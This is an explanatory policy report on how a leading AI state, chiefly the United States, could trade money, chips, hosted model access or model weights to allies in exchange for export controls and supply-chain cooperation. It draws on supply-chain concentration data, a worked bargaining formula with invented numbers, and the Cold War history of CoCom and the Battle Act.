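# Sharing the Benefits of Advanced AI with Allies in Exchange for Security Cooperation

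## Why a leading state would trade AI benefits for allied cooperation

A state whose companies have the most capable AI, currently the United States, could share some of the benefits with its allies in exchange for help with its security aims. It could offer money, computer chips, access to its strongest models, or a say in decisions about those models. The allies might stop selling chipmaking machines to a rival, keep supplying parts that nobody else can make, or outlaw dangerous AI systems at home. The idea is new, and much of the writing on it proposes what governments could do rather than describing what they have done.

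In a simple two-country case, the United States has an AI model far better than anything its ally can build, and the ally has the only factory that can make a part the model depends on. Each would lose a great deal without what the other has, so both have reason to trade. Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024), a long essay on the strategic case, gives a different example. The United States would let allied governments use private, cutting-edge models while monitoring what they do with them, and the allies would take steps at home to keep weaponised AI from spreading. Justen cites as a precedent the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped Western Europe recover after the Second World War and gave the United States stronger alliances and new markets.

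A loose version of the bargain already exists. In December 2025 the United States and six partners signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a framework for cooperation on minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. Bean defends the grouping in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but notes that critics call it non-binding and centred on the United States. A declaration of this kind does not settle what each member owes the others.

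### The layers of advanced AI and who controls them

What each side can offer depends on its role in producing AI. An AI model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Training and running a model takes specialised chips called accelerators. A company such as Nvidia designs the accelerator, and a factory prints the circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Other plants make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A packaging step then joins the memory and processor into one part. The finished accelerators go into data centres, where the developer trains the model.

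The developer can then publish the model's weights, so that anyone with enough chips can run the model. Or it can keep the weights private and sell hosted access, in which customers send requests over the internet and the model runs on the provider's computers. Hosted access lets the provider monitor what customers do and cut them off. Firms in almost any country can build applications, such as a coding assistant or a hospital's record system, as long as they have access to a model.

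Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated most of these layers are, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index familiar from competition law. The index squares each supplier's share of the market, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares, a market with one supplier scores 10,000 and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American competition authorities call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. A firm with 90% of a market contributes 90², or 8,100, by itself.

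| Layer or step | Leading share, in Akimitsu's data | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium production (a metal used in chips) | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | about 10,000 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | Taiwan, 92% | not available |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea), about 57% | 4,174 |
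| Cloud computing | three American firms, 63% together | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | largest provider, 19% | about 1,150 |

Allies are strongest where the index is highest. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and Chinese chipmakers cannot buy them. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that American and Dutch export rules also reduced ASML's other sales to China in 2025. The Netherlands therefore already provides some of the cooperation that a bargain would require.

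Taiwan's 92% share comes from a 2021 source and may be out of date, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) confirms the dependence on Taiwan. It reports that TSMC fabricates virtually every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's, although a TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. The ranking of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) suppliers is changing, but the top two are both South Korean. SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung had 33%, according to Kwon (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The only other supplier, Micron, is American.

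Japan's hold over chipmaking, which is harder to quantify, comes from supplying many of the other machines that a chip factory needs. Akimitsu finds that five firms account for 70% of sales in that market. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), names Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea as the states with which the United States has had to coordinate its restrictions on AI chips for China.

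The United States is strongest in the parts of the AI supply chain closest to the user. In May 2025 it had about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips, and China had 15%, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of that year five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run models. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, come only from the United States and China. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere also train general-purpose models, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) places both below the frontier because they use too little compute.

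China complicates the American position because it supplies both AI models and raw materials. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025 and American ones released 68, so the American advantage lies in the quality of its best models rather than their number. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which gives allies a fallback. China also refines nearly all the world's gallium. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that no country, including the United States, can fully control the inputs to frontier AI.

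Akimitsu separates two sources of bargaining power for the supplier of a bottleneck input, the threat to raise its price and the threat to cut off supply. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip, so even a steep price rise would hardly matter, but a cut-off would matter a great deal because the chip can't be made without it. Akimitsu makes the argument about minerals, but the part about lost supply applies to any input with a single maker. A leading state therefore wants an ally with a bottleneck to keep supplying it and to refuse to supply its rival, both of which are worth far more to it than a discount.

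The ally's bargaining power is also limited. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that ASML relies on a network of specialised suppliers of optics, lasers and electronics. A company can also decide which customers get its scarce capacity, so a government does not automatically control a bottleneck on its territory.

### Benefit sharing and power sharing

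Some gains from AI cost the leading state little more than money to share, but sharing others reduces its lead. Justen defines benefit sharing as giving another state gains from AI that do not significantly change the balance of power between the two. Power sharing gives the receiver enough to change that balance, though Justen calls the distinction fuzzy.

Justen treats financial help as the standard example of benefit sharing, and for modest sums that seems right. CNAS finds that, outside the ten biggest spenders, a country's disclosed public investment in its own AI projects rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. A grant of that size could double such a country's effort and still leave it far from the frontier. But Justen adds that a very large grant that the giver cannot take back starts to look like power sharing, since the recipient can spend it on data centres, researchers or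 weapons. Washington keeps some control over what an ally can buy with the money as long as it licenses exports of chips like Nvidia's, which are used in 45% of the national infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks.

Justen classes sharing a frontier model's weights as power sharing, alongside sharing offensive military technology or a veto over frontier AI development. An ally with an irrevocable copy of the weights can run the model without asking, retrain it for purposes the developer would have refused, and keep using it after the alliance deteriorates. The leading state can neither see nor stop any of this. Each extra copy is also another place where the weights could be stolen.

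Even so, giving an ally a copy of the weights does not always transfer much power. A model two or three generations old may be no better than what anyone can download, and Justen suggests older models as one way to share while keeping an edge. An ally with few data centres could run its copy for the army and a few ministries but not for the whole economy. Whether the ally receives the weights is therefore a less useful test than what it could do afterwards that the giver could not prevent, and how much that would matter while the model stayed near the frontier.

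Justen's definition compares only the giver and the receiver, so it has a gap when the receiver is an ally. A gift that leaves the United States as far ahead of South Korea as before could still change South Korea's position against its neighbours. Justen does mention that selective sharing could upset states that feel left out, and that better missile defences could unsettle long-standing deterrence. Both are changes in power, but the definition would count them as benefits.

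The distinction affects what an ally will agree to in return. Justen argues that a state asked for a serious sacrifice, such as ending its own advanced AI programme, may not settle for benefits alone, because the United States could later break its word and keep the technology. Hosted access counts as a benefit because it can be monitored and cut off, but this also makes it worth less to the ally. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts an example from June 2026, when an American export order led the developer Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for users everywhere.

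### The motives for sharing

Governments, companies and the United Nations have all called for sharing the benefits of AI, but for different reasons, which Dennis and colleagues sort into three groups. Some advocates want faster growth in low- and middle-income countries, where reliable internet access and computing hardware are scarcer and the gains from AI may arrive late. Others want technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. A third group has geopolitical aims, such as cooperation on AI governance.

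Exchanging benefits for security cooperation belongs with the geopolitical aims, because the states that hold the bottlenecks are mostly rich and the leading state wants their help. Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" for any effort to widen international access to AI's benefits, including the transfer of computing power and training methods. Justen would count some of these efforts as sharing power.

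Dennis and colleagues distinguish several geopolitical reasons for sharing AI benefits. Access to AI could reward states for adopting common safety standards. Defensive tools, such as software that finds security flaws or systems that detect epidemics early, could protect both giver and receiver, since attacks and diseases cross borders. Sharing could win diplomatic support for measures such as export controls. It could also ease a race to build more powerful systems, because a state that expects a share of the benefits loses less by coming second.

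Sharing technology could also draw more states into the race. Dennis and colleagues point to models of AI competition in which it narrows the gap between leader and follower, so a state that would have stayed out sees a chance of winning and joins. Sharing money or finished products carries less of this risk than sharing training methods or chips.

For anyone who values a country's self-determination, an arrangement that leaves the country reliant on American models is a failure. Dennis and colleagues observe that a leading state with geopolitical aims may see the same reliance as an advantage, since it can threaten to withdraw access to make the country comply. Rich allies can see this as well as poor ones, and the 184 national AI projects in the CNAS index suggest that many governments already worry about it.

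There are also reasons to doubt that a leading state would make the offer. Dennis and colleagues note that if companies sell their models worldwide anyway, a government programme to share them may be redundant, and an ally has no reason to make policy concessions for something it can buy commercially. The bargain has value only for access that companies don't sell, for instance because a model is too dangerous for general release. In that case, the government may prefer to keep the model for itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises this possibility and suggests a compromise resembling the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which allies get limited access to an advanced combat aircraft while the United States has priority access to its capabilities and gains the most.

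### A coalition for safety, or a longer lead

Justen's essay describes two outcomes that sharing could help bring about, and they lead to different bargains with different allies. It does not propose a particular treaty.

One reason to share benefits is to build a coalition of states committed to safe AI development. Justen draws on *Chips for Peace*, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe in which members regulate AI safety at home and agree not to spread high-risk capabilities. Every state gains if the others follow such rules, but each can spare its own industry the expense by staying outside. Benefits for members only would "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation", in words that Justen quotes. The coalition needs broad membership, since a dangerous developer could otherwise move to a country that had not joined. Its rules would also have to apply to the leading state.

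The other outcome is a more secure American lead. In a close race, each side has reason to skip tests that might make it fall behind. A state with a comfortable lead could pause, do more safety research, evaluate its models properly and consider how to bring them into society. Allies can help widen the lead. In Justen's example, the United States could offer Taiwan stronger protection and financial benefits in return for a secure supply of chips and tougher export controls against competitors. This plan needs only the few partners that control bottlenecks such as chip supply. Justen also suggests giving rivals narrow, defensive AI systems if they credibly agree to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal American model weights.

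The second plan works only if the leader uses its lead to proceed more cautiously. Allied help can produce that lead, but a deal over lithography machines or memory chips doesn't oblige Washington to slow down. Justen acknowledges the risk that an American project could build new models faster than its safety work can keep up.

The structure of the American industry makes the danger larger. A lead over China does not slow competition among American companies, and Akimitsu finds the frontier divided among many developers, with a concentration index of only about 490 when each organisation is counted separately. It is also unclear whether the government could slow these companies. Justen notes that the gains from AI may go mainly to companies, and that the more ambitious forms of sharing are realistic only if the government and the laboratories work closely together. An ally that has tightened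 its export controls has already contributed to the American lead, but it has no say in how the United States uses that lead unless it bargained for one.

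## Deciding what to ask of allies and what it is worth

A leading state that wants to trade AI benefits for allied help must first decide what help to ask for. Some requests take up little more than officials' time, while others could cost one of the ally's largest companies billions of dollars in sales. The size of the offer has to reflect what the ally would give up and what it could get elsewhere.

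### What a leading state may ask for

Many of the possible requests appear in two American plans. *Agile Alliances* (2020), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes ten joint projects on AI. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a coalition to study how enemies might use the most advanced models and to prepare defences.

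| Request | What the ally would do | What it would cost the ally |
|---|---|---|
| Matching export controls | Refuse to sell a rival the goods that the leading state already refuses to sell | Lost sales, and possible retaliation by the rival |
| Secure bottleneck inputs | Keep supplying scarce parts, protect the factories, perhaps build new ones in the leading state | Less freedom to choose customers, and less bargaining power once production exists elsewhere |
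| Sites and power | Provide land, permits and electricity for data centres | Grid capacity that homes and other industries could have used |
| Security standards | Screen foreign investors and visa applicants, guard data centres and model weights | Less foreign money and talent, plus the expense of the safeguards |
| Limits on dangerous systems | Require tests before release and forbid some systems at home | Slower domestic developers, and perhaps a national AI programme |
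| Military and intelligence integration | Adopt compatible systems and share information on threats | Exposed secrets, and less ability to act alone |

Export controls are especially hard on an ally that makes chip equipment, because the loss falls on very few firms. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. CSET recommends such controls to keep China dependent on imported AI chips. The Netherlands would share the resulting security with every other ally, including those with no chip equipment to sell.

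An ally may give up little by agreeing to supply the leading state, since its companies want to sell anyway. It gives up much more if the leading state asks those companies to build factories on the leading state's soil. For example, each advanced plant that TSMC opens in America slightly reduces Taiwan's bargaining power.

An ally with no company near the frontier can promise to limit dangerous systems without giving up much, but the promise is also worth little to the leading state at first. It becomes more valuable if training gets cheaper or developers consider moving to the ally's country.

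Intelligence work needs much more trust. Zelikow and colleagues expect that testing models for dangerous uses and building defences may require classified data and law-enforcement records. An ally that joins in will have to share some of its secrets with its partners.

CSET also names the best partners for each of its projects. It picks Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore and the Netherlands for controls on chip hardware, and Canada, Australia, Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan for making military systems work together. Only Japan is on both lists, so the leading state will usually want different things from different allies.

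### When an ally accepts

An ally has reason to accept an offer if the expected benefit, minus the cost of doing its part, is better than what it could get by refusing:

p × B − C > O

B is the value of the promised benefit to the ally, and p is the chance that the leading state keeps its promise. C is what the ally loses by complying. O is the outside option, the best the ally can do if it refuses. B, C and O must be measured from the same starting point, such as the ally's position today.

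In an example with invented numbers, an ally's firms earn $3 billion a year from selling chipmaking equipment to China. The leading state asks the ally to end those sales in return for guaranteed access to its best models and chips. The ally values this access at $8 billion a year and thinks there is an 80% chance of getting it. If it refuses, it keeps its sales and can earn another $2 billion a year by building services on models that anyone can download. After subtracting the lost sales, accepting is worth 0.8 × 8 − 3 = $3.4 billion a year. The ally accepts because this is more than the $2 billion it would earn from those services.

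Small changes can reverse the answer:

| Invented case ($ billion a year) | p | B | C | O | p × B − C | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original offer | 0.8 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3.4 | Yes |
| The ally trusts the leading state less | 0.6 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 | No |
| China retaliates, at a cost of 2 | 0.8 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | No |
| Less trust, but the leading state will block the sales anyway | 0.6 | 8 | 3 | −1 | 1.8 | Yes |

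Rearranging the condition shows that the ally would accept only if its level of trust, p, is greater than (C + O) / B. In the original case this threshold is 5/8, or 62.5%. A leading state with a history of broken promises therefore has to offer a larger benefit for the same help. If the ally saw only a 50% chance that the promise would be kept, the benefit would have to be worth more than $10 billion.

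The last row shows the effect of pressure. If the leading state can block the sales without the ally's consent, the ally loses them even if it refuses the deal. Its outside option falls from 2 to 2 − 3 = −1, and it accepts an offer it would otherwise have turned down. With trust at 60%, the smallest benefit the ally will accept drops from about $8.3 billion to $3.3 billion.

The formula treats the ally as a single decision-maker, which it isn't. One equipment maker might bear nearly all the cost while hospitals, banks and ministries enjoyed the benefit, so the government might have to compensate that company before agreeing to the deal. The formula also assumes that the ally bears the full cost whether or not the promise holds. That is reasonable if Chinese competitors take over the lost market, but too pessimistic if the ally could start selling there again.

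The leading state has to make a similar calculation. Blocking a sale is worth a lot if the rival would need ten years to replace the machine, but very little if it would need only two. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales only push Chinese firms to build their own tools faster, Stanciuc reports. Dassen has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, the United States would be giving allies benefits in return for a delay that its own request had shortened.

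### How the United States bought export controls after 1945

After the Second World War, the United States used aid to get Western Europe to restrict its trade with the Soviet bloc. By the end of 1952 it had provided about $25.8 billion in net grants and credits, according to a letter from President Harry Truman (Truman Library, 1952). Economic aid, much of it from the Marshall Plan, accounted for $23.1 billion. Britain received $6.4 billion of that, France $4.5 billion and Italy $2.4 billion.

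In November 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom. Its members met in secret in Paris and agreed on lists of goods that none of them would sell to communist countries without the others' permission. CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone, and its decisions had to be unanimous. Bown (2023), a trade economist, notes that unanimity was not a problem at first, when the allies were still recovering from the war and depended on American money.

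*Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a chapter by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, credits American economic leverage with creating CoCom and holding it together in its early years. It compares the aid with the trade at stake:

| Year | American aid to Western Europe | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | $6.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 1952 | $2.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
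| 1953 | $4.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 1955 | $2.0 billion | $2.5 billion |

The comparison understates the leverage from aid, because aid was mostly a gift, while a country that lost a dollar's worth of sales kept the goods it would have sold.

Congress wanted to tie the aid to the controls. In May 1951 it passed the Kem Amendment, which denied economic aid to any country that sold the Soviet bloc goods usable in making arms. Each recipient also had to certify every month that it had made no such sales, according to a statement by Truman (Truman Library, 1951). A more flexible law, the Battle Act, replaced the amendment that October. The Battle Act had passed the House unanimously and the Senate 55 to 16, according to the U.S. State Department.

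The Battle Act (U.S. Congress, 1951) required the United States to end all military, economic and financial aid "forthwith" to any country that knowingly allowed the shipment of an embargoed item. The Act allowed no exception for arms or atomic materials. For other goods, the president could continue the aid if ending it would clearly harm American security. In deciding, the president had to consider the country's contribution to the common defence, the importance of the aid to the United States, the country's need for imports from the Soviet bloc, and the quality of its export controls.

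Presidents used the exception repeatedly. In 1952 Truman continued aid to the Netherlands after it shipped oil-drilling equipment to Poland, to Italy after it shipped a grinding machine to Romania, and to Denmark after it delivered a tanker to the Soviet Union. The United States had argued strongly against the tanker sale, as Truman's letter that July shows (Truman Library, 1952), but Denmark went ahead and kept its aid. That December, Truman excused Britain, France and Italy for shipments worth $2.5 million. President Eisenhower excused four countries in August 1953 and another five in March 1954, which had shipped about $6 million of strategic goods, Time reported. Presidents thus decided at least 15 times in little more than two years to continue a country's aid, and the United States never ended any country's aid under the act.

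Truman explained in his December letter why he continued the aid. Ending it would have endangered a $25 billion investment in Western defence over $2.5 million of goods that had already been shipped. He argued that it would also have led Britain and Italy to sell more strategic goods to the East. Britain grew only 40% of its own food and bought grain and timber from the Soviet bloc, and Italy got an eighth of its imported coal there. They needed dollars to buy these things elsewhere, and much of that money came from American aid.

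The threat may have had some effect despite the waivers. Allied governments knowingly permitted about $15 million of embargoed shipments in 1952 and 1953, when the non-communist world's exports to the Soviet bloc totalled $2.7 billion. About three-quarters of the $15 million came from contracts older than the embargo lists. When the United States asked its allies to freeze and review such deliveries, they cancelled about a quarter of those outstanding. The Office of Technology Assessment suggests that allies may also have disliked seeing their sales listed in public reports to Congress. It could not determine whether aid continued because the act had worked or because Washington wanted to avoid a confrontation.

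The effect of aid is also hard to separate from that of fear of the Soviet Union. CoCom's embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, with the Korean War under way, then shrank to 118 by July 1958, after the war had ended and aid had fallen. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the changes both to East-West relations and to European pressure for more trade. The United States also accepted losses from refusing to trade, and Wallerstein and Snyder (1991) point out in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* that its economy was strong enough to absorb them.

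Aid helped create a common system of controls and made it affordable for the allies, but the threat to withdraw all aid was too drastic to carry out over the sale of a tanker or a grinding machine. A threat to cut off an ally's AI access would have the same weakness if the ally's defences, or its supply of chip equipment to the United States, depended on that access. CoCom outlasted the leverage that aid had provided, and its European and Japanese members still considered it useful in 1979, when Congress repealed the Battle Act.

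### Whether benefits buy alignment

Cold War Europe is only one case, and economists have looked for a more general answer in UN General Assembly votes. *Does US aid buy UN general assembly votes?* (Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele, 2008) covers 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and compares how often each country voted the same way as the United States each year with the American aid it received.

A simple comparison could be misleading, because the United States may give more to countries that already agree with it. Dreher and colleagues therefore used aid from Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden to predict American aid. These donors tend to favour many of the same countries, but earlier research found that they paid little attention to UN votes, so the part of American aid that follows theirs should reflect need more than politics.

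They found that a 1% increase in American programme aid, which is not tied to particular projects, raised agreement with the United States by about 0.03%. If a country agreed with the United States on 40% of votes, a 10% increase in this aid would raise that to only about 40.1%. General budget support, which governments can spend largely as they like, had the clearest effect, while project aid had no reliable effect in the same test. The other large Western donors did not appear to buy votes. The prediction from the four small donors was statistically weak by the usual rule of thumb, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

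Chiou, Hug and Høyland (2020), in *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly*, cast doubt on some findings of a 2015 study by Carter and Stone. That study concluded that democracies were more critical of American positions but often voted with the United States because of its rewards and punishments. It modelled voting as a game in which the recipient first votes with or against the United States, which then decides whether to reward or punish it. The method assumed that no unmeasured factor influenced both sides' choices. Chiou and colleagues dropped that assumption, and in their preliminary results democracies were no longer necessarily more susceptible to punishment.

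They also found many cases in which a country voted against the United States and then received more aid. This fits a 2018 study by Woo and Chung, which found that after the Cold War aid tended to rise for countries whose votes were moving away from the American position. The United States may have been trying to win these countries back. *Contesting Influence*, by Caiazzo, Panizza and Zazzaro, finds that the United States commits more aid where China commits more funds, especially to countries with close American ties. A rival's offer seems to increase what the United States gives for an ally's cooperation, and loyal allies may notice if less loyal countries get a better deal.

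Evidence from the UN Security Council is closer to the case of allies because the Council's decisions can bind states. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, a study of votes from 1960 to 2015, finds that American allies receive more direct aid when they vote with the United States. But a government usually gives up far less by casting a vote than by closing a major export market. These studies make it plausible that benefits can influence allies, but they offer little guidance on how much an ally would want in return for an export control on chip equipment.

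### Pressure on the makers of chip equipment

The United States can also make it harder for an ally to refuse. Its main legal tool is the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. A Dutch or Japanese machine can therefore need an American licence even if it never passes through the United States.

In October 2022 the United States restricted its exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, then pressed the two main foreign suppliers, Japan and the Netherlands, to do the same. In 2023 Japan placed 23 types of equipment under export controls, and the Netherlands restricted some deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which are older than ASML's EUV models but can still make fairly advanced chips. Because both countries had cooperated, the United States exempted them when it extended the foreign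 direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, so they could keep applying their own rules.

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026 and now before Congress, would make that right much less secure. Stanciuc reports that it would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The bill covers more DUV machines than the Dutch rules do. It would also restrict the servicing of machines already in China, which could hurt Chinese factories quickly because the machines need regular maintenance.

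IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The lost profit would be smaller, since ASML would not have to pay to build and service the machines it didn't sell. If profit were a third of sales, the loss would be $3 billion, the figure in the invented example above. An ally with an 80% chance of receiving its reward would then need a benefit worth at least $3.75 billion, even if its outside option were worth nothing.

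The reported terms of the MATCH Act include no such payment. The Dutch foreign ministry called measures of this kind "unacceptable between partners", arguing that each country sets its own export rules. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the government was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, the government will ask the United States not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper that cites Reuters. In early December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the bill might be delayed until the following year.

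The Dutch reaction shows why the −1 in the invented example is too simple. That value holds only if the ally acts alone and accepts the loss. An ally can instead recruit other governments, threaten retaliation or help its companies use fewer American parts. Any of these raises the value of refusing to the ally, and the last also weakens the foreign direct product rule.

Pressure also works better for some requests than for others. The United States can block the sale of a machine that depends on American technology, and can check fairly easily whether the machine has arrived. It can't use the foreign direct product rule to make an ally share intelligence candidly or test AI models carefully. Those requests need a willing partner, and a government that has just lost a public fight over its largest technology company may not be one. Bown favours working with allies over unilateral bans. But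 the offer has to be larger than in 1949, because the allies are no longer poor. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* argues that the foundations of America's earlier economic influence have since unravelled.

### Whether keeping allies at the frontier is the leader's job

Some Americans, including David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, doubt that the United States should feel obliged to help its allies keep up. In a 2023 Fox News interview, *Retired Gen. David Petraeus on AI and U.S. responsibility to allies*, he said that the first task was to keep the United States at the cutting edge, and that it was "not our job entirely" to make sure that allies kept pace. NATO members have always had unequal technology, and Petraeus did not regard a gap in AI as a massive problem. The United States has often lent allies capabilities they lacked, such as drones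 or medical evacuation by air.

Petraeus made a large exception for sharing that serves the American national interest, and said there were a number of such cases. One is interoperability, the ability of allied forces to use their systems together. He called sharing agreements a "two-way street" and thought the closest partners should get the most attention. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control" that would keep cutting-edge AI within a small group of countries, though even that group would include Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

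Allies that control bottlenecks, such as ASML's machines and Taiwan's chip factories, are another exception. Zelikow and colleagues argue for working with allies partly because the networks that produce chips, tools and cloud infrastructure are spread around the world. When the United States makes an offer to the Netherlands or Taiwan, it is therefore trading for something it needs, whether or not it has any duty to help them.

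The bottleneck argument supports compensating the states whose cooperation is hard to replace, not giving every ally the best models. That compensation could be money or military protection. Canada and New Zealand don't control a comparable step in chipmaking, so the case for sharing frontier AI with them has to rest on military and intelligence ties, or on the value of common safety rules.

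## Choosing which benefits to offer

A leading state can offer an ally many benefits in exchange for its help, some of them unrelated to AI. Justen, in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, lists four main kinds. The United States could offer money and resources, including electricity grids and disaster insurance, or access to American AI. It could improve the ally's security with missile defences, counter-terrorism intelligence or, in the extreme, protection by American nuclear weapons. It could also give the ally a say in decisions about new models. Justen adds promises of restraint, such as a guarantee not to carry out certain surveillance.

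Dennis and colleagues look only at AI and divide its benefits by stage of production. A state can share the resources that go into AI (chips, data, skilled people and training methods), access to finished models, or the financial proceeds. Sharing resources could help someone build a dangerous system. Each resource is also of little use without the others, since a country with chips but no engineers can't train a model. Sharing access makes it easier for criminals and hostile governments to misuse the models. Sharing proceeds is safer, and the recipient can spend the money on anything, but companies have legal duties to their shareholders and voters often dislike foreign aid. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

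For a security bargain, it is more useful to order the options by how much control over AI the leading state gives up.

### From money to model weights

**Money and infrastructure.** A state that pays in money keeps all its technology. Money also suits an ally whose losses fall on one company, because the government can pass the payment on to that company. But only a large sum would interest a rich ally. The Netherlands can already borrow cheaply, so an American loan would be worth little to it. Help with power plants and grids may be worth more to an ally that lacks the electricity to run the data centres it wants.

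**Information about threats.** The leading state may learn of a danger before its allies do. Suppose an American company, while testing an unreleased model, found a weakness in the cryptography that protects an ally's banks and ministries. The United States could warn the ally privately before the weakness became public.

A briefing like this gives an ally more time to replace vulnerable systems. A more detailed briefing makes it easier for the ally to check and repair its systems, but would also be more useful to an attacker if it leaked. The United States can't take the information back, although it can leave the ally out of the next briefing.

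The United States might give such a warning even if it got nothing in return, because it is safer when its allies' networks are secure. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China, to prevent collisions in space. Information is also hard to trade piece by piece, because an ally can't tell how useful a warning is until it has heard it, and by then it has no need to give anything in return. A standing promise of early briefings would be easier to trade.

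**Applications.** An application does one job, such as detecting epidemics or finding flaws in a hospital's software. The ally gets something useful without gaining much ability to build its own AI. If the application runs on the provider's computers, the provider can switch it off. A copy installed on the ally's computers is harder to withdraw, but a narrow tool is less dangerous if it is stolen or misused.

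**Hosted access to older or restricted models.** A general-purpose model can do many jobs, including some the giver didn't foresee. The giver can limit the possible uses by offering an older model or blocking some of them. The ally will compare the offered model with the best one it can download for free, and may find little difference.

**Hosted access to the newest models** lets the ally's companies and ministries use the same models as their American counterparts for as long as the access lasts. The developer keeps the weights, but a customer could still train a competing model on large numbers of the hosted model's answers, or let an outsider use its account.

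**Chips.** An ally with its own chips can train models, adapt existing ones or run whatever it likes. But someone could smuggle the chips to a rival, or the data centre could rent them to the rival's companies over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an American rule issued in November, covers both risks. It requires a licence to send chips to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt from the second requirement if they report on their chips.

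A country can share computing power without handing over the chips. Dennis and colleagues suggest cloud subsidies, which the giver can raise, lower or end, and a shared pool of computing power modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A cloud provider could also check whether a customer was training a risky model. Chips with built-in limits on their use might eventually provide a similar safeguard on the ally's own premises, but they need much more research.

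Sharing a frontier model's weights leaves the provider with less control than sharing any other benefit. Weights and chips are each more useful to an ally that has both.

The table compares the seven options. The ratings are rough, and a large enough offer of almost anything would change them.

| Benefit | Value to the ally | Ease of withdrawal | Risk of leakage | Shift in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
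| Money and infrastructure | Flexible, but a rich ally needs a lot of it | Giver can stop future payments only | None for the technology | Small, unless the sum is very large |
| Information about threats | High if it comes early enough to act on | Giver can stop future briefings only | High if it includes methods of attack | Usually small |
| Applications | Limited to one job | Easy if hosted | Low | Small |
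| Hosted older or restricted models | Depends on what the ally can download | Easy | Low | Small |
| Hosted newest models | High | Easy | Moderate, through copied answers and shared accounts | Moderate while access lasts |
| Chips | High if the ally has power and engineers | Hard after delivery | High without inspections | Large in big numbers |
| Weights of a frontier model | Highest if the ally has enough chips | Impossible | High, since every copy is a target for theft | Large |

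### Why the safest offers are worth less

The leading state can cut off hosted access if an ally breaks its side of the deal, but the ally could also lose access when it has done nothing wrong. A ministry that has rebuilt its work around an American model could lose access because of a trade dispute. After the American export order of June 2026, the government took 18 days to restore access to Anthropic's latest models, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

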